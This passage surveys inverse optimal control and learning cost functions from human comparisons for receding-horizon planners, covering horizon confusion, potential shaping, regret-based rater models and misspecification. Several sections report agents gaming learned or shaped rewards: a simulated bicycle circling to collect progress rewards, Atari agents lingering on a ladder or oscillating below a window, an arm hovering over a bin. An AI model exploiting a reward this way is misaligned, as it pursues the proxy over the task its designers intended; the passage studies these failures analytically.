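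The $mn$ limit doesn't apply to comparisons, because the engineer can show raters trajectories that the controller would never produce. A machine with one motor and two state variables has only two gains, which are not enough to determine the three entries of Q. Raters' answers about three suitable pairs of trajectories can determine them if the logistic model is right.

### Why more observations may add nothing

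Suppose the vacuum cleaner drives 0.6 metres when it is one metre from the dock and 0.3 metres when it is half a metre away. Because $u=Mx+b$ is a straight line, the vacuum cleaner must drive 1.8 metres when it is three metres away. Every cost that fits the first two observations predicts this, so observing it would not rule out any of those costs.

In general, a new observation adds nothing if its state lies in the affine hull of the earlier ones. The affine hull of two points is the line through them, and that of three points not on a line is the plane through them. At most $n+1$ observations can therefore contribute, however long the machine runs. Without linear terms, the line must pass through the origin, so at most $n$ observations can contribute, and for the vacuum cleaner a single observation away from the dock is enough. More data from inside the hull can still average out measurement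 noise, but to narrow down the cost, the engineer has to start the machine from a state outside the hull.

By the same argument, predictions can be exact even when the cost is not identified. All the costs that fit the observations produce the same actions throughout the affine hull of the observed states, and therefore everywhere if that hull is the whole state space. Otherwise, the error in the predicted action at a new state is at most the state's distance from the hull times the size of the error in $M$.

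The linear terms are an extreme case. An observer who knows Q and R also knows $M$ and lacks only $b$. One observation determines $b$, and therefore the action in every state, but it can never determine $q$ and $r$ together, because they have $n+m$ entries and $b$ has only $m$.

Suppose that a vacuum cleaner with Q = R = 1 and N = 1 always comes to rest ten centimetres from the dock. One explanation is that the cost favours that spot ($q=-0.1$, $r=0$). Another is that it penalises driving forwards and rewards reversing ($q=0$, $r=0.1$). In both cases, the first action is

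$$u=\frac{x-0.1}{2},$$

so watching the robot for longer will not help.

The two explanations agree only at the horizon the robot was using when the observer saw it. With N = 2, the robot still stops at ten centimetres under the first cost, but it stops at 3.3 centimetres under the second. This is because the planner now counts the benefit of being closer to the dock twice, while the robot drives there only once. Jin and colleagues prove that predictions are exact when the horizon is unchanged, and this example shows that the condition is necessary.

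These results also assume no constraints. When a motor reaches its limit, the controller's actions no longer follow the same linear rule, so a state inside the hull can provide new information.

### A test at shorter horizons

Jin and colleagues tested how well an inferred cost works when the horizon changes. They simulated a machine with a position, a velocity and one motor, which replanned at every step with N = 10. R was known, but Q had three unknown entries, more than $mn=2$, so the actions could not determine it. The data were eight states and actions from a single run.

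The test compares three methods. Inverse receding-horizon LQR (linear-quadratic regulator) searches for a Q under which the first action of each plan matches the observed action. Ordinary inverse LQR ignores replanning and treats the eight actions as one eight-step plan. The third method fits a policy by linear regression of the actions on the states, without using a cost.

With exact data and an unchanged horizon, the first and third methods predict every action correctly. The table gives the mean errors for 1,000 new states when the true controller plans only four or two steps ahead. The first two methods replan at the new horizon with their inferred cost, but the fitted policy cannot adapt.

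| Method | N = 4, exact data | N = 2, exact data | N = 4, 5% noise | N = 2, 5% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse receding-horizon LQR | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Inverse LQR, ignoring replanning | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Fitted policy | 0.70 | 1.86 | 0.68 | 1.84 |

With exact data, modelling the replanning roughly halves the error, and having any cost function makes a larger difference. The inferred Q differed from the true matrix by 0.24, about 11 per cent of the true matrix's size. The actions at N = 10 did not rule out this error in Q, which becomes visible at shorter horizons.

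In the noisy condition, each recorded action had a random error with a standard deviation of 5 per cent of the typical action. This almost closed the gap between the two methods that infer a cost, and at N = 2 the one that ignores replanning was slightly ahead. Jin and colleagues attribute this to noise masking the mismatch between the two planning models. But the noise also lowered all six mean errors, and since noise adds no information, luck probably played a part. With one machine and one eight-step run, the noisy results are weak evidence about which of the two methods is better. The advantage of both over the fitted policy is much larger and hardly changes with noise.

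### Confusing the cost with the horizon

In that test, the observer knew the true horizon during learning. Without that knowledge, even the single weight of the vacuum cleaner is uncertain. With R = 1 and Q = P = $w$, the gain for a horizon of N is

$$g_N=\frac{w+g_{N-1}}{1+w+g_{N-1}},\qquad g_0=0.$$

If $w=1$, a one-step planner has a gain of 0.5 and a two-step planner has a gain of $1.5/2.5=0.6$. A one-step planner with $w=1.5$ also has a gain of 0.6, so it moves the robot identically to the two-step planner from every starting point. Planners with longer horizons can have the same gain too, with $w=0.917$ for three steps and $w=0.9$ for an unlimited horizon. An observer who assumes too short a horizon will overestimate the weight on distance, because a longer horizon and a larger weight on distance both make the robot drive faster.

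This is harmless if the engineer runs the learned cost at the horizon assumed during learning, because the gain is again 0.6. But at an unlimited horizon, the gain is 0.618 with $w=1$ and 0.686 with $w=1.5$.

The error can be worse when there are several weights, because the fitted weights can get the controller's priorities backwards. *eXplainable AI for data driven control* (2025) fits costs with an unlimited horizon to the behaviour of MPC controllers on a machine with two state variables, using 30 runs of 30 steps each. For a controller with a ten-step horizon, the fitted weights resembled the true ones. For one with a five-step horizon, they put more weight on the second state variable, although the controller's actual cost put more on the first.

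An observer can sometimes infer the horizon from the gains. Consider the machine that Jin and colleagues simulated, which acts every 0.2 seconds, but with a cost that penalizes only position and effort. A one-step planner responds to where the machine would be after 0.2 seconds without a push, which is its position plus 0.2 times its velocity. Its velocity gain is therefore 0.2 times its position gain, whatever the weights. A two-step planner also responds to where the machine would be after 0.4 seconds, so its ratio is higher, up to 0.35. The observer can tell the two planners apart because there are two gains and only one unknown weight. If the cost might also penalize velocity, the two gains are no longer enough to identify the horizon, because a one-step planner with a suitable velocity weight can also have a ratio of 0.35.

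### Estimating the horizon along with the cost

Several methods recover a cost when the horizon is unknown, but they assume that the machine makes one plan and carries it out. *Observation-based Optimal Control Law Learning with LQR Reconstruction* (Qu, He and Duan, 2023) reconstructs a mobile robot's target, cost weights and horizon from its observed trajectories. The robot uses the same gains whenever it has the same number of steps left, so an observer can align completed trips at their ends, estimate the gains for each step by regression, and compute the weights from those gains.

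The observer finds the horizon of a new trip still under way by simulating the reconstructed planner with different horizons and comparing each simulated path with the part of the trip seen so far. The mismatch falls until the candidate horizon reaches the true one and then rises. Comparing the mismatches at two consecutive integers therefore shows whether the true horizon is longer or shorter, so the observer can use binary search.

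Mistakes about the horizon matter less when it is long. Qu and colleagues prove this for their linear setting, and the effect can appear within a few steps. With $w=1$, the vacuum cleaner's gains for horizons of one to four steps are 0.5, 0.6, 0.615 and 0.618, so mistaking three steps for four would hardly affect the predicted action. For the same reason, even slight noise would make the two horizons impossible to distinguish.

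Qu and colleagues also suggest that a robot could hide its weights from an attacker by using a horizon shorter than $mn(m+1)(n+1)/2$ steps, which is 72 for three state variables and three motors. This seems too strong. Their theorem shows that enough sufficiently varied steps determine the weights, but it doesn't show that fewer steps can't. In this example there are 17 unknown weights after fixing the scale, and each step has nine gains, so a horizon of two gives 18 gains, which could be enough by count alone.

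In the earlier and simpler version in *Control Input Inference of Mobile Agents under Unknown Objective* (Qu, He and colleagues, 2023), the robot makes a new plan only after a disturbance. The observer can push it to trigger a new trip, then watch that plan unfold. This isn't possible with a robot that replans at every step. The vacuum cleaner's constant gain of 0.6 fits Q = 0.9 and a terminal weight of 1.5 at every horizon, so the mismatch is the same for all candidate horizons and the binary search can't narrow them down.

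Zhang and Ringh (2022), in *Statistically consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time indefinite linear-quadratic systems*, let the horizon vary randomly between trials, though each trial is again a single task that runs to its end. They fix R and assume that the observer knows the longest possible horizon, that this horizon sometimes occurs, and that the starting states cover every direction. Under these and some technical conditions, they prove that the remaining weights are identifiable and that their estimates converge to the true values as the number of trials grows, even with noise in both the motion and the measurements.

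Other methods avoid estimating the horizon. Many approaches to inverse optimal control use costates, which measure how much the remaining cost would change if the state changed slightly. They usually start from the known costate at the end of the plan and work backwards, which requires knowing when the plan ends. *Online Inverse Optimal Control for Control-Constrained Discrete-Time Systems* (Molloy, Ford and Perez, 2020) works forwards instead and treats the first costate as an additional unknown. Its method can update the estimate after every observed action, and it skips actions at a motor's limit, where the usual optimality equation need not hold. *Constrained Inverse Optimal Control with Application to a Human Manipulation Task* (2018) treats a stretch of behaviour as the lowest-cost path between two fixed points. If the whole motion is optimal for an unlimited horizon, every stretch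 of it is optimal between its endpoints, so the observer can choose the stretches with the least noise.

Both methods would return $w=0.9$ for the replanning vacuum cleaner and fit the data perfectly, whether the true controller had $w=1$ and a two-step horizon or $w=1.5$ and a one-step horizon. The perfect fit would not reveal that the assumption of a single plan was false. If the demonstrator is an existing controller, the engineer can usually look up its horizon, but this is not possible for a person or animal. *A Model of Predictive Postural Control Against Floor Tilting in Rats* (2021) estimates a horizon of 0.96 seconds for rats balancing on a tilting floor, but its search did not vary the cost weights, so the estimate depends on the assumed cost.

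## Analysis of the gap between what raters see, what the planner sees and what follows

Suppose a delivery robot can reach its destination by two four-step routes. Route A is smooth but ends in a steep ramp, so its steps cost 1, 1, 1 and 9. Route B crosses gravel before a level finish, so its steps cost 2, 2, 2 and 0. The robot cannot switch routes after it starts. Route A costs 12 in total and route B costs 6, so the robot should take B.

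The planner looks three steps ahead and has no terminal cost, and raters watch clips of the first three steps of each route, so neither the plan nor the clip reaches the ramp. The planning horizon N and the viewing length L are both 3, while the consequence span H is 4.

A rater who adds up only the visible costs compares 3 with 6. Under the logistic model, the probability that this rater prefers B is

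$$\frac{1}{1+e^{6-3}}=0.05.$$

A rater who realises that the ramp is coming compares 12 with 6 and prefers B with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{6-12}}=0.998.$$

### What the learner and the planner do

If the rater adds up visible costs and the learning program assumes partial return, the program's model of the rater is correct, and with enough varied clips it learns the correct stage costs. The planner then takes route A, because 3 is less than 6. Replanning doesn't help, because the new plan reaches the ramp only after one step on route A, when the robot can no longer turn back. More comparisons won't help either, because the learned cost is already correct.

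The answers of the rater who foresees the ramp imply that the three visible steps of A cost 6 more than those of B. From these answers, the same program might assign a cost of 4 to each step of A and 2 to each step of B. These costs are wrong, since smooth floor should cost less than gravel, but they make up for the planner's short horizon and lead it to take route B.

The planner chooses the better route only while everything else stays the same. If builders replace the ramp with a lift that has zero cost, route A's total cost falls to 3 and it becomes the better route. The planner still avoids it, because the program has assigned the ramp's cost to the floor in front of the ramp. If the learned cost depends on the type of floor, the robot will also avoid smooth floors in other buildings.

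A longer horizon can also do harm. Suppose gravel costs 5 per step, so B costs 15 in total and A is better at 12. The foreseeing rater's answers might lead the program to assign a cost of 12 to A's first three steps and 15 to B's, and a three-step planner correctly takes A. The engineer then learns from other clips that ramps cost 9 and extends the horizon to four steps. The planner now counts the ramp twice, so A appears to cost 21 and the robot takes B.

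### Shaping the cost of a plan that stops early

Both learned costs lead to sensible behaviour over some horizon. They are related by potential shaping, which adds $\Phi(x_{i+1})-\Phi(x_i)$ to the cost of each step. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that this never changes which policies are optimal, and that no other kind of addition has this guarantee without further assumptions about the task.

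Their paper responded to a practical problem in which programmers give a learning agent extra rewards for progress, and the agent collects them without finishing the task. This happens often. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the theorem, describes a 1998 experiment in which a simulated bicycle earned a reward for riding towards its goal but no penalty for riding away. It learned to ride in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. If the extra reward is based on a potential, riding away loses exactly what riding closer gained, so a full circle earns no extra reward.

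The proof takes a few lines. Let $q(x,u)$ be the total cost of taking action $u$ in state $x$ and acting optimally afterwards. If the action leads to state $x'$, then

$$q(x,u)=c(x,u)+\min_{u'}q(x',u').$$

Subtracting $\Phi(x)$ from both sides, and adding and subtracting $\Phi(x')$ on the right, gives

$$q(x,u)-\Phi(x)=\left[c(x,u)+\Phi(x')-\Phi(x)\right]+\min_{u'}\left[q(x',u')-\Phi(x')\right].$$

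This is the same equation for the shaped cost, with $q-\Phi$ in place of $q$. Shaping thus lowers the total cost of every action in state $x$ by the same amount, $\Phi(x)$, so the best action does not change. If the task ends and costs are not discounted, $\Phi$ must be zero at the end.

A planner that stops after N steps doesn't reach the end. The additions telescope, and its total becomes

$$\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}c(x_i,u_i)+\Phi(x_N)-\Phi(x_0).$$

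Only $\Phi(x_N)$ differs between plans, and it acts as a terminal cost. Two cost functions that are equivalent over a whole task can therefore make a short-horizon planner behave differently.

Let $\Phi$ be the cost-to-go. It is 6 at the start, since the best route costs 6. After three steps it is 9 on route A and 0 on route B. The shaped costs of the two plans are

$$3+9-6=6\qquad\text{and}\qquad 6+0-6=0,$$

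so the three-step planner takes route B. A one-step planner does too. After one step the cost-to-go is 11 on A and 4 on B, so the shaped costs are $1+11-6=6$ and $2+4-6=0$ again. In general, this choice of $\Phi$ turns the cost of each step into its regret, so a planner that looks one step ahead acts optimally.

Comparisons of complete trips with the same start and end therefore can't distinguish the rater's own cost from shaped versions of it. The program can assign the ramp's cost to the last step or the first, and a three-step planner avoids the ramp only if the cost is on the first. If the program sees only complete trips, treats each of the eight steps in A and B as a separate unknown and penalises large weights, it will spread the difference of 6 evenly, assigning 0.75 to each step of A and −0.75 to each step of B. The three-step planner then takes B, although it would take A with the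 true costs.

A cost with few weights has less room for this ambiguity. In the vacuum-cleaner example, $x_{i+1}=x_i-u_i$, so shaping with a quadratic potential $\varphi x^2$ adds

$$\varphi(x-u)^2-\varphi x^2=\varphi(u^2-2xu).$$

The usual cost has no term in $xu$, so it can't absorb this addition. This makes it easier to determine from comparisons, but it also means the stage cost can't account for what happens after the planning horizon, so the planner needs a separate terminal cost. A neural network can represent almost any potential, so its stage cost is harder to determine from comparisons but can account for what happens after the horizon without a separate terminal cost.

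### Mistaking regret for a cost

The program that attributed the ramp's cost to the floor assumed that its rater judged clips by partial return, but the rater judged them by regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows what such a program learns in general. Both preference models add up one number per step for each clip and put the difference between the two sums into the logistic function. A program that fits one number per step to this rater's choices will therefore learn the negated regret of each step, which reinforcement learning calls the optimal advantage, and use it as a reward.

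The simplest way to use the learned function is to act greedily, always taking the action with the highest advantage, which requires no planning. On the two routes, entering A has an advantage of −6 and entering B an advantage of 0, so a greedy robot takes B.

A planner can also safely use the exact advantage as its reward. In every state, optimal actions score 0 and all others score less. The highest possible total from any state is therefore 0, whatever the discount factor, and an agent achieves it only by taking optimal actions throughout. An MPC planner with per-step regret as its stage cost would likewise act optimally at any horizon, as long as the engineer doesn't add an ordinary terminal cost, which would count the future twice.

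The harm comes from errors in the learned function. Since comparisons of equally long clips don't determine the constant $k$, the best action may score slightly above or below zero. If some loop through the states has a positive total reward, an agent that maximises total reward will repeat it forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will try to end the task as soon as it can, even when it should carry on.

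Knox and colleagues tested this prediction in 90 small grid worlds with simulated raters who judged by regret. They varied the number of comparisons, the clip length and whether the raters made mistakes, for a total of 1,080 runs. In 1,005 of these, acting greedily and treating the function as a reward performed equally. In 73 of the other 75, the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which method did better. Both methods were close to optimal in the remaining two. When Knox and colleagues shifted the function so that the best action in each state scored exactly zero, they found no difference between the methods.

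They don't recommend this shift in practice, because it could change the best behaviour if raters actually judge by partial return. Instead, they suggest including clips that run past the end of the task. This moves the highest scores towards zero but not all the way, so some bias for or against ending the task remains.

The constant doesn't affect the choices of a planner with a fixed N, but errors that vary from state to state can. Suppose the program has learned each regret correctly except for an extra amount $b(x)$ that depends on the state. A one-step planner ignores $b(x)$, since all its options start in the same state. A planner with a longer horizon will steer towards states where $b(x)$ is low. So if raters have already taken the future into account, lengthening the horizon can make behaviour worse even without a loop.

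Chatbot training is an example of the greedy method. Developers commonly fit a reward to people's comparisons of single replies and train the model to maximise it one reply at a time. If raters judge by partial return, this requires the strange assumption that later turns don't matter. Knox and colleagues point out that if raters judge by regret, the fitted function is an advantage function, and choosing the highest-scoring reply at each turn is also right for the whole conversation.

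### Separating costs from forecasts

The regret model assumes that the rater knows how the task will continue. Suppose the rater wrongly believes that route A ends in a lift that costs nothing to use. The rater compares 3 with 6 and prefers A. A program that uses the regret model and accounts for the ramp will infer that route A costs only 3 with the ramp included, and therefore that this rater doesn't mind ramps.

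Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a preference model that allows for such mistakes. They call the score of a clip its bootstrapped return, which is the reward inside the clip plus the rater's own estimate of the reward still to come. In terms of costs, the rater compares

$$\sum_{i=0}^{L-1}c(x_i,u_i)+V(x_L),$$

where $V$ is the rater's forecast of the remaining cost. The program learns $c$ and $V$ together. For the rater who believes in the lift, it can record a forecast of 0 at the end of the clip of route A and still learn from other clips, in which robots climb ramps, that climbing costs 9.

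Their main theorem gives conditions under which this separation works. Some reward function must describe the rater's preferences over infinite futures, and the rater must imagine a continuation of each clip and prefer the clip whose imagined future is better. The imagined behaviour and dynamics may be wrong, but they must be the same for all clips, and the starting point must not affect how often each state occurs in the long run. Then every pair of $c$ and $V$ that reproduces all the rater's preferences between clips contains a correct $c$. The rater's beliefs change the learned reward only by a constant, the average reward the rater expects.

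The same paper compares raters and programs that make different assumptions. In the table, "yes" means a program with unlimited data learns a reward that ranks policies correctly. In the two rows on regret, the program knows the true dynamics.

| How the rater judges | Program assumes partial return | Program assumes regret | Program assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
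| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return does well in the first row because it includes partial return as the special case $V=0$. Regret's failure there is more surprising, and Marklund and Van Roy illustrate it with two states. In the good state, staying has a tiny cost and leaving has none. In the bad state, every step has a cost of 1. A rater who judges one-step clips by partial return prefers leaving the good state to staying in it. A program that assumes the rater judges by regret infers that leaving is optimal and sends the agent to the bad state.

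In the last row, the result of a program that assumes partial return depends on which clips the engineer shows. If an action usually appears in clips that end well, the program credits the action for the ending.

Learning two functions takes more data. Marklund and Van Roy simulated two raters who wanted a robot to reach the corner of a five-by-five grid. One wrongly believed that the robot could leave through a wall and re-enter on the opposite side. The program recovered the same reward from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons, or 600 per square, to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, even with raters who followed the assumed model exactly. The error fell more slowly when the forecasts were large relative to the rewards.

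It fell faster when all clips ended in the same square, because the forecasts then cancel. An engineer with a simulator can easily produce such pairs, such as two arm motions that start and finish in the same pose but move differently in between. These pairs give no information about $V$, but an MPC engineer may not need it from the rater, because a computer can calculate the cost-to-go from the stage costs and a model of the machine.

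If clips share a starting state but end in different places, the split between $c$ and $V$ is ambiguous. Adding $\Phi(x_{i+1})-\Phi(x_i)$ to each step and subtracting $\Phi(x_L)$ from the forecast changes every clip's score by the same amount, $-\Phi(x_0)$, so the comparisons stay the same. The ambiguity is harmless if the planner uses the learned $c$ and $V$ together, because the added terms cancel in the same way in every plan, whatever its horizon. It matters if an engineer reuses $c$ alone in a short plan.

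### Treating means as ends

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, ask how bad it is when a program fails to separate reward from forecast. One might expect little harm, since rewarding states from which the goal is close could guide an agent towards it. They construct an example with three states in which even a slight mixture leads to the worst possible behaviour:

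- In the start state the agent earns nothing, and each attempt to leave succeeds only with a small probability $\varepsilon$.
- In the intermediate state it loses 1 per step, and it can stay or move on to the goal.
- At the goal it earns a large reward $M$ and returns to the start.

The best policy always moves on and earns $\varepsilon(M-1)/(1+2\varepsilon)$ per step on average. With $M=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this is 0.97. The worst policy stays in the intermediate state and loses 1 at every step.

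The intermediate state has a high value because the goal is one step away. Suppose the learned reward is 5 there instead of −1 but is correct elsewhere. Under this reward, staying earns 5 per step, while moving on earns only about 1 per step on average, because the agent must spend around a hundred steps in the start state before each visit to the goal. An agent that maximises the learned reward therefore stays in the intermediate state forever.

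With these numbers, a mixture of 97 per cent true reward and 3 per cent value is enough to produce this behaviour. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value, however small, produces it once $M$ is large enough and $\varepsilon$ is small enough.

They also prove that the usual learning method can produce the extreme case. In their proof, raters judge by bootstrapped return, the learning method assumes partial return, and each pair of clips compares two single transitions from the same state. If these pairs link all the states, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

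This is consistent with the finding that the optimal advantage is a safe reward, because an advantage subtracts the value of the state the agent leaves. In the example, staying in the intermediate state has a regret of about 2 at every step, so an agent that minimises regret moves on. If the reward is the value itself, the agent collects that value again at every step it stays. Marklund and colleagues let the learned reward depend only on the state, so it cannot take the form of an advantage.

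They see the same pattern in a 2018 experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. In *Private Eye*, another agent kept moving left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding. Neither case exactly fits their definition of a mixture, and they leave a general theorem to future work.

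Their analysis identifies two warning signs: the agent can't return to the rewarding state often, and it can remain in a state that is nearly as valuable but yields little reward. Many standard control tasks have neither. A vacuum cleaner that should rest at its dock can stay in its best state indefinitely, so rewarding it for being near the dock does little harm. Both signs are present when a robot arm repeatedly picks up parts and drops them into a bin. If raters favour clips that end with a part just above the bin, the arm may learn to hover there.

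### Learning with a shorter horizon than the true one

Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a short planning horizon can help when data are scarce. Their data are demonstrations, given as $n$ pairs of a state and the expert's action in it. The expert maximises reward with a discount factor $\gamma_0$. Their method fits a reward using a smaller factor $\hat\gamma$, which has much the same effect as a shorter planning horizon, and then uses the same $\hat\gamma$ to choose actions under that reward.

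Their theorem bounds how much worse than the expert the resulting policy can be from any starting state. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss is at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\hat\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{|S|\,|\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|}{\delta}}+\frac{\gamma_0-\hat\gamma}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\hat\gamma)}R_{\max}.$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step, $|S|$ is the number of states, and $|\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|$ is the number of policies that some allowed reward makes optimal at the discount $\hat\gamma$. The first term is the error from estimating the reward with limited data. It shrinks as $n$ grows and increases with the horizon. The second term is the loss from acting with the wrong discount, which falls to zero as $\hat\gamma$ approaches $\gamma_0$. Because raising $\hat\gamma$ toward $\gamma_0$ increases the first term and decreases the second, an intermediate discount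 can give the lowest bound.

The bound is very loose. With $\gamma_0=0.99$, no policy can earn more than $R_{\max}/(1-0.99)$, or 100 times the largest reward. Learning with $\hat\gamma=0.9$ makes the second term

$$\frac{0.99-0.9}{0.01\times0.1}=90,$$

so it allows a loss of 90 out of a possible 100. For 100 states, 100 demonstrated actions and $\delta=0.05$, the first term adds at least another 39, even if only one policy is possible. The total of 129 guarantees nothing, since no policy can lose more than 100. At the true discount, the first term alone is at least 3,900. The formula shows why a trade-off is plausible, but the discount that minimises such a bound need not minimise the actual loss.

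Xu and colleagues attribute the first term's growth partly to overfitting, since more policies can be optimal with a longer horizon, from just one when $\hat\gamma=0$ to nearly all of them as $\hat\gamma$ approaches 1. But the count of one seems to require the doubtful assumption that all allowed rewards agree on which action has the highest immediate reward in each state. Without such a restriction, a reward of 1 for following any given policy and 0 for deviating makes that policy optimal at every discount, so the number of policies doesn't grow. The factor $1/(1-\hat\gamma)^2$ still makes the first term grow.

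The experiments are better evidence that a shorter horizon can help. Xu and colleagues tested two standard inverse reinforcement learning methods on four tasks:

- a 10-by-10 grid with four rewarded squares
- a 15-by-15 grid with six rewarded squares
- a grid whose rewards depend linearly on nearby objects
- a grid whose rewards depend nonlinearly on nearby objects

The expert's discount was 0.99 throughout. The error for each amount of data was the number of states in which the learned policy chose a different action from the expert's, averaged over ten randomly generated versions of each task. The best discount for learning was below 0.99 on all four tasks, with both methods and at every amount of data. With few demonstrations, the error typically fell as the discount increased, then rose sharply.

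As the amount of data grew, the best discount first fell and then rose. The rise fits the theorem, since more data reduces the first term and so allows a longer horizon. The theorem doesn't explain the initial fall, because the bound favours the shortest horizons when data is scarcest. Xu and colleagues suggest that with very few demonstrations, the program needs a long horizon to choose actions in states the demonstrations don't cover.

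An engineer can choose a discount without the theorem. Xu and colleagues fitted a reward at each of 20 discounts using 80 per cent of the demonstrations, and kept the discount whose reward best predicted the remaining 20 per cent. This did almost as well as choosing with full knowledge of the expert's policy. The same procedure could select a horizon for learning from comparisons by predicting held-out answers, although they didn't test that.

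The two routes suggest why a short horizon need not lead to worse actions. An expert takes route B, and a program that learns a cost from this choice by assuming a three-step planner must assign a higher cost to the visible part of A than to that of B. As with the vacuum cleaner whose horizon was unknown, the learned cost is wrong but gives the right action at the horizon used for learning.

### Longer clips or a better terminal cost

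Longer clips resolve the disagreement between the raters but don't fix the planner. If the clips of the two routes last four steps, both raters compare 12 with 6 and prefer B with probability 0.998. Even with the correct stage costs, however, a three-step planner without a terminal cost still takes route A. The planner also needs either a longer horizon or a terminal cost that accounts for the ramp.

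They also give fewer answers for the same viewing time. *SP3O* quantifies this trade-off for a preference model that adds a forecast to the clip's reward. The forecast is what the controller on the screen would go on to earn if it continued as it is, so raters need not know the optimal behaviour. The paper assumes that the forecast is off by at most $\nu$. If raters watch $n$ steps in total, in clips of $L$ steps, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the error in the estimated quality of the controller is at most

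$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}+\gamma^{L-1}\nu.$$

The first term is sampling noise, which grows with $L$ because there are fewer clips to average over. The second is the raters' forecasting error, which matters less when the forecast starts later. With $\gamma=0.99$, lengthening clips from 5 steps to 50 reduces the second term from $0.96\nu$ to $0.61\nu$ but more than triples the first. Longer clips are therefore worthwhile only with a large labelling budget or poor forecasts. The same trade-off applies to undiscounted MPC, although the formula doesn't carry over directly.

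In an experiment with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the best clip length increased with the labelling budget, as predicted. The experiment tested clips of 5 to 40 steps with six budgets, the largest 32 times the smallest. However, the raters were simulated, and their forecasts were the rewards that the robot went on to collect. People watching a five-step clip would forecast less accurately, so for them the best length is probably greater. *SP3O* also trains the controller directly, without learning a cost function, so its results are weak evidence of how well a planner would do with a cost learned from such clips.

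Its preference model suggests a way to improve a planner in stages. If raters' forecasts describe the current controller correctly, a program can learn them as a terminal cost. A planner that minimises the stage costs plus this terminal cost will do at least as well as the current controller, because it can always choose the same actions. Raters can then watch the improved controller, and the process repeats.

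A terminal cost learned from people doesn't have to be very accurate. The three-step planner takes route B as long as the forecast for the ramp is above 3, so it still chooses correctly if a rater expects the ramp to cost 4 instead of 9. It chooses the wrong route if it uses the forecast of the rater who counts on the lift. In that case the engineer should keep the learned stage costs, discard the forecast and compute the cost-to-go from a model of the building. Researchers have done something similar on a PR2 robot, using long plans to reshape the cost of a short-horizon planner.

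Computing the terminal cost works only if the stage costs are right for states beyond the end of the clips. If no clip shows a robot on a ramp, the only information about the cost of climbing comes from the raters' forecasts. A few short clips that start at the foot of the ramp would supply this information directly, and they would take less viewing time than making every clip long enough to reach the ramp.

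## Analysis of errors in the assumed model of the rater

A program that learns a cost function from people has to make assumptions about them, and these are never exactly true. Four kinds of assumption can fail, each independently of the others:

- **How the person scores a trajectory.** The program may add up costs when the person judges by regret or by the worst moment.
- **Which features the cost may contain.** The person may care about noise when the cost covers only distance and effort.
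- **Which alternatives the person has in mind.** A demonstrator may have picked the better of two awkward motions, not the best of all possible ones.
- **How the planner or the machine works.** The program may use the wrong horizon, discount factor or dynamics.

Researchers call any such mismatch misspecification. Most of the theory about it concerns demonstrations, and only some of it carries over to comparisons.

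### A rater who judges by the worst moment

Suppose a robot arm should stay out of a marked zone, and its violation at each step is the number of centimetres it reaches into the zone. The violations are 2, 2 and 2 in trajectory A, and 0, 0 and 5 in trajectory B. The rater judges each trajectory by its largest violation, and so prefers A.

The program assumes that the rater adds up violations, each multiplied by an unknown weight $w\ge 0$. A then costs $6w$ and B costs $5w$, so the logistic model gives

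$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{w}}.$$

The model assigns the rater's answer its highest probability, 50 per cent, when $w=0$. The best fit is therefore a weight of zero, as if violations did not matter, although this rater cares about nothing else. More answers about the same pair won't change the fit. If the program allowed negative weights, it would learn to reward intrusions.

Other pairs can hide the problem. With violations of 1, 1 and 1 in clip C and 0, 0 and 4 in clip D, the rater prefers C, and so does the sum. If a share $p$ of the questions resemble A against B and the rest resemble C against D, the best weight is

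$$w=\ln\frac{1-p}{p}\quad\text{for } p<\tfrac12,$$

and zero otherwise. The weight is 2.2 when $p$ is 10 per cent, 1.1 when it is 25 per cent, and zero when it is half. The rater's standards are the same throughout, so the learned weight depends on which clips the engineer happened to show.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves a general version of this for comparisons. With unlimited data, the logistic fit minimises the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the rater's true choice probabilities and the fitted ones. KL divergence measures how much worse the fitted probabilities predict the rater's choices than the true ones do, and it is zero when the two agree. The average weights each pair by how often it appears in the data.

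Pukdee and colleagues also show when the logistic form is right. Each clip must have a single score, and the log-odds of preferring one clip to another must equal the difference in their scores. An engineer can check whether the log-odds of preferring A to B and B to C add up to those of preferring A to C, as this condition requires. A rater who judges each clip by its worst moment can pass this test, with the negated worst violation as the score, so the error in the example comes from the sum rather than the logistic form.

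Squaring the violations ranks this pair correctly, since A then costs 12 and B costs 25. But seven steps with a violation of 2 cost 28, so a long mild intrusion can still cost more than a short deep one. A quadratic cost has a similar problem when fitted to a rater who judges by settling time, meaning how long the machine takes to stay near its target. For the arm, instead of squaring the violations, the engineer can add the largest violation so far to the state and put a terminal cost on it, which lets an ordinary MPC planner minimise the largest violation.

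There is some reason to expect such raters. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) points out that the usual model assumes people assess every step independently and then add up their assessments accurately, with equal weights. It contrasts this with the peak-end rule from psychology, by which people give extra weight to the most intense moments and to the end.

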